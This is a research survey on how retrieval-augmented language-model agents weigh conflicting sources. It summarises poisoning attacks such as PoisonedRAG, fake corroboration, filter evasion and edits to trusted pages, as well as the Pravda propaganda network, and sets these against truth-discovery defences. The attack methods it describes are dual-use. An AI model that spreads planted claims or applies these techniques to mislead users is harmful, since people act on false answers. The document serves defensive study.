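# How retrieval-augmented agents should weigh conflicting and possibly poisoned sources

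## Retrieval, conflicting claims and poisoned sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search and uses them to answer a question. This gives the model facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, and it lets a reader trace an answer back to a page. A retrieval-augmented agent does this as part of a longer task. It searches documents or a knowledge graph, chooses what to look for next, and bases its answers or actions on what it finds. Its conclusions depend on text that other people wrote, some of which is wrong and a little of which may exist only to mislead.

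Database researchers have worked on conflicting sources since the 2000s, when they began merging records from large numbers of websites. Their methods, called truth discovery, jointly infer which claims are true and which sources deserve trust, usually without known correct answers to check against. Some versions also look for sources that copy from others. The researchers mostly had careless sources in mind rather than hostile ones. Whether the methods also work against someone who deliberately plants documents depends on a few assumptions that are hard to guarantee.

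### From corpus to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure in eight steps, summarized here. The system draws on a corpus, D, which may hold encyclopedia pages, news, company files or the crawled web. An encoder turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a user asks a question, q, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the k documents whose vectors are closest. These "top k" documents are written D_q. The system puts them and the question into one prompt. The language model, G, then produces the answer, y = G(q, D_q), using the prompt and what it learned in training.

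None of these steps tests whether a document is true. The retriever measures how closely a document's subject matches the question, and a false page about a person's employer matches as well as a true one. k is also small, often five, so the model reads only a handful of texts out of millions.

An agent repeats the procedure. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model at each step either sends new search queries or stops and answers. Each search result includes an address, a title, a short snippet and sometimes the full text. Repeated searching lets an agent check doubtful claims, but it also lets early documents affect more than the answer. *FORGE* (2026), a study of agents that write long research reports, points out that evidence found early reshapes the research plan and so determines what the agent retrieves later.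 Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes or past solutions that they search in the same way. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats memories and graph stores as part of the same external knowledge that attackers can target, because a false entry there can persist across sessions.

### Items, claims, sources

Truth discovery needs more structured input than a collection of documents. An item is a question of fact with a value to be found, such as the employer of a named person. A claim is a source's statement that an item has a certain value. A source is anything that a claim is attributed to and that carries a weight, such as a website, author, account or database. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses "object" for the item and records each claim as an object, a source and a value.

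Reliability is the probability that a claim by a given source is true. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, call it accuracy and define it as the fraction of a source's values that are true. They also identify the field's central difficulty, which is that measuring a source's accuracy requires knowing which values are true, and deciding that is easier when the sources' accuracy is known. Truth-discovery methods typically start with a guess, then repeatedly re-estimate accuracy and truth from each other until the estimates settle.

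Deciding what counts as a source takes some judgement. A Reddit comment could count towards the track record of the whole site, the forum, or the account that posted it, and an attacker could exploit each choice in a different way.

### Why sources disagree

Two pages can contradict each other for different reasons. If one gives the capital of Georgia as Atlanta and another as Tbilisi, both are right and the question was ambiguous. A staff page that still lists someone who left last year is out of date. A bookshop that drops the third author from a book's listing has made an honest error. Historians who publish different death tolls for the same famine may have weighed the same archives differently, which is a real controversy that an agent can't settle by counting the websites that give each figure.

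The remaining kind is deliberate falsehood, which can be entirely invented. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators made up a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and posted fabricated expert reviews, rankings and testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

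These kinds of conflict are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues open their survey with the height of Mount Everest, for which a Google search returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. Majority voting picks the first figure, and they give the last as the true height. But the three figures match measurements published in 1999, 1856 and the 1950s respectively, and in 2020 China and Nepal jointly announced a fourth, 8,848.86 metres, or about 29,032 feet. The apparent errors largely reflect differences in when and how the mountain was measured.

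The distinction matters because the standard model of truth discovery assumes that each item has one true value and every other value is false. That assumption fits honest error and deliberate falsehood. It also fits outdated claims if the item includes a date, and ambiguity if someone has already distinguished Georgia the country from Georgia the US state. It does not fit controversy. Database researchers have measured how often several of these causes occur in web data, but an agent facing a single contradiction still has to work out which one caused it.

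### False claims and hidden instructions

A planted document can also do harm by telling the model to drop the user's task and do something else, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Weighing sources doesn't solve this problem, because a command is neither true nor false. Truth discovery deals with the poisoned claim, which *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes as "a false fact, not an instruction".

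In at least one test, models resisted hidden commands better than false evidence. Chen and colleagues hid text in web pages where a human reader would not notice it, and varied only whether the text gave the agent a command or false evidence. Averaged over 13 models, the commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the false evidence in 2.4%. The average for false evidence rose to 24.8% when several openly visible pages of different types appeared to agree on the false claim.

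### PoisonedRAG

Work on poisoned claims starts from the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), first posted in February 2024 and published in 2025. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it; the paper's example is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker cannot read the corpus and cannot query or inspect the language model. In the harder, black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. The attacker can only add a few texts to the corpus, for instance by editing Wikipedia or putting up a website.

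The attack works only if the retriever ranks the planted text among the top k for the question and the model gives the false answer when it reads that text. Texts that met only the retrieval condition rarely worked, succeeding about 3% of the time on one question set.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three standard sets, planted five texts per question, and had the system retrieve five. These are the black-box results with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time:

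| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Correct answers without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. The share of planted texts among those retrieved matters more than their share of the whole database, the figure that made the paper famous (five in 2.7 million, or about two in a million). On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model usually had no genuine document to work from. The experiment therefore shows how easily an attacker can fill a short list of search results, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model chooses between true and false documents when it sees both. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five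 texts, so that some genuine ones were included, the success rate fell.

### What later benchmarks found

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the black-box attack with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and found a success rate of 62% on Natural Questions instead of 97%. They attributed the gap mainly to the change of model. When they added more correct texts to the corpus, the success rate dropped to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one. In the original corpus, most questions had only one correct text among the top five, so the planted texts had little competition. This is the most encouraging result in the early literature, because it suggests that honest support (the number of honest sources that state the true value in a usable form) protects a system even without a purpose-built defence.

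Abundant correct evidence protects less well against stronger attacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a method that plants only one text per question but still outperformed earlier attacks. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the success rate of one variant fell from 88% on the original corpus to 50% and then 20% on the enlarged ones, which is still high enough to be a serious threat.

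Some published attack success rates also depend on how researchers score answers. The usual test checks whether the false value appears anywhere in the answer, so it also counts answers that mention the value only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question and scored the same 100 HotpotQA answers twice. The attack succeeded on 60 by text matching. A language model, asked whether each answer endorsed the false value, classified 35 as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain. Zou and colleagues had found similar rates with text matching and human judgement, so the scoring method does not explain their high rates. The two methods give different results when a model has mixed evidence and its answer rejects some of it.

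Results vary more widely for agents on the web. Chen and colleagues replaced some real search results with fabricated ones across 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attack's overall success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Success rose with the number of distinct sources that appeared to back the false claim, but stayed flat when the same source was repeated. So the agents discounted crude repetition but failed to check whether sources that looked different really were.

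*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) reports a far steeper fall. The study used fictional websites about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory, and placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the true articles were still available and searches were unlimited. It made 6.61 tool calls on average, against 6.45 without the false article, so the contradiction prompted almost no extra checking. In a small sample of people using the same search tool, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the invented setting probably explains part of the difference from Chen and colleagues, whose agents could draw on prior knowledge of real products.

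More recent agents still have this problem. Bi and colleagues tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on recommendations involving invented brands. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages fixed and changed only the presentation, from bare assertion to pages with ratings, certificates and reports. When Claude Opus 4.8 had seen the fake brand, it endorsed it in 29.7% of cases with bare assertion and 51.6% with the apparent corroboration. Across the ten agents, the rates at the most elaborate level ranged from 31.7% to 69.4%. The average ability to recognise the bad evidence fell steadily from level to level, though not every model followed that pattern.

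*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites the highest attack success rate in this range, 90.5%, for the worst case in SafeSearch, a set of 300 tests that each insert one unreliable website into real search results. The survey also reports that agents that follow up and cross-check often reduce the influence of a single planted page, but that an attacker who can place coordinated pages in the results of every query is much more successful.

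These percentages measure what happens after the attacker's content gets through, not the chance that a given user gets a poisoned answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's pages reach the search results, and Bi and colleagues count only cases in which the agent saw the fake brand.

### An adversary who knows the method

Most of these attacks were static, meaning they weren't designed around a particular defence. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and plans for it. Bin Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge for the filter they built. The attacker may be unaware of the filter, know that it exists, know which model it uses to judge documents, or know everything down to the thresholds. They tested only the first two. On Natural Questions, 3% of attacks by the unaware attacker succeeded against the recommended configuration. When the attacker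 knew about the filter and reworded the planted texts to get past it, 32% succeeded without the slowest of the filter's three checks and 15% with it. The researchers call the lack of tests against the two stronger attackers the most important remaining limitation of their evaluation.

Four of an adversary's powers matter most for truth discovery: adding documents, creating identities so that one person's pages appear under many names, sometimes editing pages that others already trust, and knowing the method. It is fair to assume the adversary knows the method when the algorithms have been in the public literature for years. Zou and colleagues support this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret.

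Researchers disagree about how much of the third power to assume an attacker has. Chen and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the attacker has no control over government sites, universities or Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents return to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages across many related questions, so a short text added to one such page can steer many reports. When they poisoned a whole Reddit forum, agents cited the planted material in 30 to 53% of cases, though it made up only 0.5 to 4% of what the agents retrieved. For anyone designing a defence, it seems safer to assume that attackers can edit trusted pages, since a false sentence on such a page benefits from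 the page's good record.

This adversary does not control the language model, the retriever's code or the honest sources it has not compromised. Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers whose main contribution was an attack on the corpus, but only 4 whose main contribution was a defence of it.

### Five sources, five researchers

A small example from Dong and colleagues shows what truth discovery is meant to do. Five sources list the employers of five database researchers.

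| Researcher | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |

(MS is Microsoft and MSR is Microsoft Research; UWisc, UCI and UW are the universities of Wisconsin, California at Irvine, and Washington; BEA was a software company.)

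S1 is right throughout. S4 and S5 copy from S3, and S5 also introduces an error about Stonebraker. Giving each source one vote produces the right answer for Stonebraker and Bernstein but the wrong answer for the other three, because S3, S4 and S5 all give the same wrong answer in those cases.

Without the copies, voting among S1, S2 and S3 gives the right answer for every researcher except Carey, on whom all three differ. Their accuracy on the other four researchers can break the tie. S1 has all four right, S2 three and S3 two, so S1's answer, UCI, is the best bet. Both fixes require knowing which sources copy and which are accurate, and nobody knows either at the outset. Dong and colleagues detect copying through shared mistakes. S3, S4 and S5 agree on false values, which suggests copying, while S1 and S2 agree on true values for three researchers, as accurate sources would even if they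 were independent.

None of the false claims in this table is deliberate. But suppose one person controls S3, S4 and S5 and wants agents to believe that Carey works at BEA. The votes would be the same, so plain voting would fail in the same way. If truth discovery can correct for honest errors here, it may also be able to correct for deliberate ones.

### The argument to be tested

Put as an argument, the hope is that truth discovery protects a retrieval-augmented agent from poisoned claims, provided that:

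1. agreement with others reveals how reliable a source is;
2. dependence between sources can be detected;
3. distinct names are distinct sources;
4. poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved;
5. the system extracts claims correctly and recognises when two of them concern the same item or give the same value.

The result in the table depends on each premise. Under premise 1, S1's claim about Carey is credible because of S1's record on the other four researchers. A planted web page may make a single claim and have no record, and an adversary who wants a good record can supply true values for the other four.

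The case against S4 and S5 depends on premise 2, and the evidence for that premise is the series of errors they share with S3. The evidence would be much weaker if the sites shared only one false value and differed elsewhere. Premise 3 concerns who controls the columns. If one person can set up S6 to S50 in an afternoon, an agent can learn little about where Carey works from the number of columns that agree on BEA.

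Premise 4 fails here for three researchers, because three of the five sources are wrong about DeWitt and Halevy, and four are wrong about Carey. Dong and colleagues' method can still recover the truth because it discounts the copies and, for Carey, gives more weight to the source with the best record. Premises 2 and 4 can therefore partly substitute for each other. The method needs an honest majority, or at least an honest advantage in weight, among the sources that remain after it discounts the dependent ones. The attack in PoisonedRAG left neither on most of the paper's questions.

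Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the table's cells are already filled in. Dong and colleagues treat values that do not match exactly as completely different, so a sixth source giving DeWitt's employer as "Microsoft" would count against MSR, although its author may have meant the same thing. An agent working from web pages must first build the table from prose, and an adversary can write prose with that step in mind.

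Even if all five premises hold, a method can only select from the values it receives. In the table, UCI appears only in S1's column. If the retriever returns the other four sources but not S1, no weighting of them can produce UCI as the answer for Carey.

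## How language models weigh conflicting sources on their own

When retrieved documents disagree and no added method weighs them, the model's training largely determines which claim it gives as the answer. Three features of the documents can influence that choice: credibility (who makes a claim), majority (how many different sources make it), and repetition (how often it appears in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it). Truth discovery handles these separately, but a language model reading the same documents may fail to distinguish them.

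### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the three influences in a controlled experiment. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions concerned 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, so no model could answer from memory. The researchers created 7,440 conflict pairs, each consisting of two tables that differed in one attribute, such as a nationality or a date of birth, which they had changed to another plausible value. They also invented the sources: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts.

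The model had to pick answer A or answer B. Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. They did this once with no sources named (context C) and once with a source attached to each table (context C′). Source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Models also tend to favour a particular position in the prompt, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged over all the pairs.

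All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked as having none. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both groups of individuals. Newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers also did better. An attacker could exploit this because the models saw only the stated figures.

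Gemma-3-4B ranked sources consistently but favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points. Both versions of each fact were invented and equally plausible, so the experiment shows that source names change answers, but not that they make answers more accurate.

A model's answers about credibility are also an imperfect guide to how it uses sources. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the earlier results. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 it produced a significant preference in the opposite direction. An article in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, describes a similar gap in deployed products. OpenAI's o3 would confirm that a Russian propaganda network was unreliable but still cite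 its pages.

### Repetition against majority

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users and varied how the social media claim appeared. The table gives the average change in source preference from a baseline with one table on each side.

| How the social media claim appears | Change, in points | Claim the models then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
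| One table that names both users | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

In the last row, one user's table appears twice, and this repetition reversed the preference of every model. When two users agreed but the prompt showed their table only once, the models still preferred the government source. So the amount of text had a large effect, and the number of users who agreed had a small one. Most of the models also preferred repeated text with no source to a sourced claim.

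This is worse than the plain voting that failed on the five database researchers in the earlier example, because voting gives each source only one vote per item, so a source can't gain by repeating itself. The small effect of two users in one table is harder to judge. Two anonymous accounts may not deserve to outweigh a civil registry, but a second source whose errors are independent of the first's should normally add some weight.

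The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

The models also rarely declined to answer, even when they had no grounds for picking a side. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right choice when two conflicting tables were equally plausible and had no sources. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%. The highest figure was 59.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B. Naming the sources lowered that to 45.8% but raised the figure for Qwen2.5-72B from 29.8% to 40.2%.

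### Training a model to ignore repetition

Fine-tuning worked better than instructions. The researchers kept the original Gemma-3-4B as a fixed "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", on 1,500 conflict pairs. Each pair came in a version without repetition (U) and a version with one table repeated (R). The training minimised

L = 0.2 · D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 · D(teacher on U, student on R)

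where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing repeats. The second, with four times the weight, penalises the student when repetition moves its answer away from the one the teacher gives without it.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private persons as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media accounts. When a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55, a 79.2% reduction. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the conflicting claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

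These are large improvements, but they come from one small model and from exact copies of a table. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in this setting. An attacker would more likely write several differently worded pages, and the experiment does not show whether the training would help against those. The training also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, so a false claim under a government's name would keep its advantage.

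The experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not let them reason step by step. More recent agents may handle crude repetition better. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested discounted such repetition, but sources that only looked distinct still swayed them.

### True and false passages together

PoisonedRAG left the model with little genuine text to read on most questions. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the mix of genuine and false text. She first asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to answer 100 factual questions from memory. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama 49. Each model then answered again after reading three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false.

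Of the 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, it missed 28 after reading three clean passages, 31 with one false passage, 34 with two and 42 with three. Of the questions that Llama had answered correctly, it missed 42% with clean passages, 48% with one false passage, 58% with two and 56% with three. Because the sample is small, the last two figures differ by only about one question.

The error figure of 28 with clean passages is surprisingly high. Yigit-Sert suggests that these passages, which came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, sometimes contained noise or incomplete evidence. She also scored the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's errors scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones, so the errors with clean passages must have averaged at most 0.4, and most of them were hedged. The rise from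 28 to 42 therefore understates the harm done by the false passages, because the model also stated its errors much more firmly.

When one of three retrieved passages was false, GPT-4o missed only three more answers than it did with clean retrieval. This fits the earlier finding that abundant correct text protects a system, although GPT-4o also had the right answers to all 74 questions in memory.

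### Source labels and the model's memory

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) first prompts the model to write a passage from what it already knows, or none if it knows nothing reliable. The model then receives this passage along with the retrieved ones, each labelled as its own memory or as external retrieval. It groups the passages that agree, sets aside the irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and picks the answer that looks most reliable.

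*Astute RAG* supports consulting a model's memory with a test on about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers with and without retrieval on 19.2% of the questions. When one of the two answers was correct, it came from memory 47.4% of the time and from retrieval 52.6% of the time, so always trusting either one would fail in about half of these cases. The paper's method chose the correct answer in roughly 80% of them and raised Claude's overall accuracy from 55.5% with ordinary retrieval to 61.7%.

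The labels themselves contributed little. Wang and colleagues removed them and compared accuracy, with figures that match their results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Question set | With labels | Without labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.2% | 48.1% | +2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 81.6% | 82.3% | −0.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 58.0% | 57.7% | +0.3 |
| PopQA (obscure entities) | 40.5% | 39.9% | +0.6 |
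| Overall | 59.2% | 58.6% | +0.6 |

The overall gain is about six extra correct answers per thousand questions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that, given the variation, it is unclear when a model can use such labels to identify an authoritative passage. The labels only separated memory from retrieval, so the test also provides little evidence about naming websites or authors. Huang warns that a model could still mistake ten copies of one article for ten confirmations, and that several passages written from memory may all repeat one memorised error.

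### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models. Whatever its purpose, the network repeats the same claims across what look like many outlets, the same pattern that misled Schuster and colleagues' models.

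NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) brought the network to wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 of the network's false claims. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with wording that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

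The 33% figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see false claims, since a third of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts because some real users do have agendas. That is a fair reason to test them, but their results should be reported separately from those for the neutral questions. The audit is also weak evidence about where the false claims came from. About 151 responses repeated a falsehood, but only 56 linked to the network's false stories, and some of those 56 were refutations. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains part of the gap. The chatbots may also have found the same claims in the state media that the network copies.

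Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) obtained a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim, although about a third of the others presented the false claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

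The researchers attribute the references to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published very little. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit, five concerned details found in Pravda stories but too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and three concerned well-known falsehoods. Of the 34 references to Pravda sites, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 in answers to the obscure ones, and none in answers about the well-known falsehoods. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, references should have appeared across all three kinds of question.

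The evidence supports Alyukov and colleagues on the narrower point that flooding the web had not made these chatbots repeat well-known falsehoods. It is a weaker reason to worry less about manipulation, because an adversary can choose an obscure topic or invent one. They note that someone may create a data void artificially. For a retrieval system, a data void is an item with no honest sources to support it, and planted documents also did best on such items in the PoisonedRAG benchmarks. The sample of 416 is also effectively smaller, because it consists of 13 questions asked 32 times each.

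Blocking the known sites offers limited protection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Copilot stopped quoting sites in the Pravda network in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

The Pravda network may also be reaching the model's memory. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of its billions of pages, and their presence doesn't prove that any model trained on them. But *Astute RAG* relies on a model's memory as an independent check on what it retrieves, and training on these pages would remove that independence.

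### Results from 2026

NewsGuard's later audits include *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The most informative follow-up is its joint test with the US broadcaster NPR, which NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Date of test | Chatbots | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
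| March 2025 (published) | 10 | 15 from the Pravda network | 34% repeated, 18% neither repeated nor refuted |
| April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | 5% supported |
| May 2025 | 10 | Pravda network claims | 24% repeated or left unanswered |
| January 2026 | 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 | 10 false claims in the news, of any origin | More than 28% repeated |
| July 2026 | 6 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter not clearly refuted |

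The rows don't form a trend, because the claims, prompts, scoring and chatbots all changed. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's general audits had doubled over a year in which chatbots gained web access and declined fewer questions.

The July 2026 test covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. It used 30 English questions about false claims, half worded neutrally and half assuming the claim was true. Unlike the earlier audits, it also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. False claims went entirely unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than on the first page of search results, even though state-linked sites appeared at similar rates in both. This is good evidence that current models can apply some judgement to what they retrieve. For instance, when asked about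 a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included the caveat that the reported signature counts seemed to originate from Chinese state media.

The judgement varied by product. AI summaries on search pages left claims unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did, and Bing's summaries failed to refute most of the claims they covered. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers that failed to refute a claim than in those that refuted one. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is true, but targeted attacks also involve rare questions.

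The language of a question may also matter. Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda and found that the answers contained disinformation more often in some languages than in others (reported in Euronews, 2026).

### Planted pages

A single web page can be enough to mislead a language model when nobody else has written on the subject. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the journalist Germain describes convincing both products that he was the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he did it with one article on his personal website, which cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. This was a single test on a joke topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed essentially no searches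 for the subject, so his page had almost no competition. The claim had no majority or repetition behind it, and a personal website sits low in the credibility ranking, but the models had no competing source to weigh against it.

Attackers can also make a false claim look credible by impersonating a trusted publication. One false claim in the July 2026 test was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It came from a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*, and pro-Russian websites and state media spread it. Meta AI attributed the claim to *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. A preference for established publications did not help here, because the magazine had never run the story.

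## Estimating a source's reliability from its agreement with others

Language models acquire their preferences among sources in training. Truth discovery estimates reliability from the claims themselves, by comparing each source with the others.

Estimates of reliability and truth depend on each other, so an algorithm usually gives every source the same reliability at first and then revises both estimates in turn until they stop changing. The final estimates may be correct, but they can also reflect a widely shared error, which is the outcome an attacker wants.

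### From doctors to websites

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) considers several doctors who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree, with no independent record of who is right. The model gives each doctor a table of error rates, which are the probabilities that the doctor records one condition when the patient has another. The algorithm uses the current error rates to compute how probable each condition is for each patient, then uses those probabilities to recompute the error rates. Because the table has an entry for each kind of mistake, the model can correct for a doctor who regularly rates patients as fitter than they are. Most later methods for websites reduce the table to a single number per source.

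TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu presented in 2007, was one of the first methods to estimate a source's reliability from its agreement with others. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, reimplemented it with a starting reliability of .8 for every source. If two such sources state the same value and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is .2 × .2, or .04. TruthFinder turns this into a score for each value by adding up −ln(1 − A) over the sources that state it, where A is a source's reliability. Part of each value's score is also added to the scores of similar values, so a bookshop that lists two of a book's authors gives some support to a listing with all three. The method then converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1 and sets each source's new reliability to the average confidence of its claims.

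TruthFinder counts the evidence for a value but not the evidence against it. If a source says that Stonebraker works at MIT, the score for Berkeley stays the same, even though the two values can't both be right.

### ACCU and the Carey row

ACCU, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2009, assumes that each item has only one true value, so support for one value counts against the others. It also assumes that each item has n possible false values, and that a source is equally likely to state any of them when it is wrong. A source with reliability A therefore states the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. The ratio of these probabilities, nA/(1 − A), measures the strength of the source's claim as evidence.

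To find the probability that a value v is true, ACCU multiplies these ratios for all the sources that state v and divides by the total for all possible values:

P(v) = product for v / sum of the products for every possible value

A value that no source states has a product of 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each source adds a weight of log(nA/(1 − A)) to the value it states, and the value with the largest total is the most probable. Each source's new reliability is the average probability of its claims.

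In the five-source table, the vote on where Carey works was a tie when only S1, S2 and S3 voted. Dong and colleagues give these sources reliabilities of .97, .6 and .4 and set n at 5.

| Source | Reliability | Claim | nA/(1 − A) | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | .97 | UCI | 161.7 | .92 |
| S2 | .60 | AT&T | 7.5 | .04 |
| S3 | .40 | BEA | 3.3 | .02 |

There are six possible values, so three remain that nobody stated, each with a product of 1. The total is 175.5, and UCI's share of it is about .92. (The scores printed in the paper do not follow from its formula, although they also favour UCI.)

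In practice nobody supplies the reliabilities, but for these three sources the algorithm can find them. If all three start at .8, their estimated reliabilities after one round are .83, .65 and .47, because S1 agrees with the majority on all four of the other researchers, S2 on three and S3 on two. In the next round UCI's probability rises from 32% to 59%, and further rounds widen the gap.

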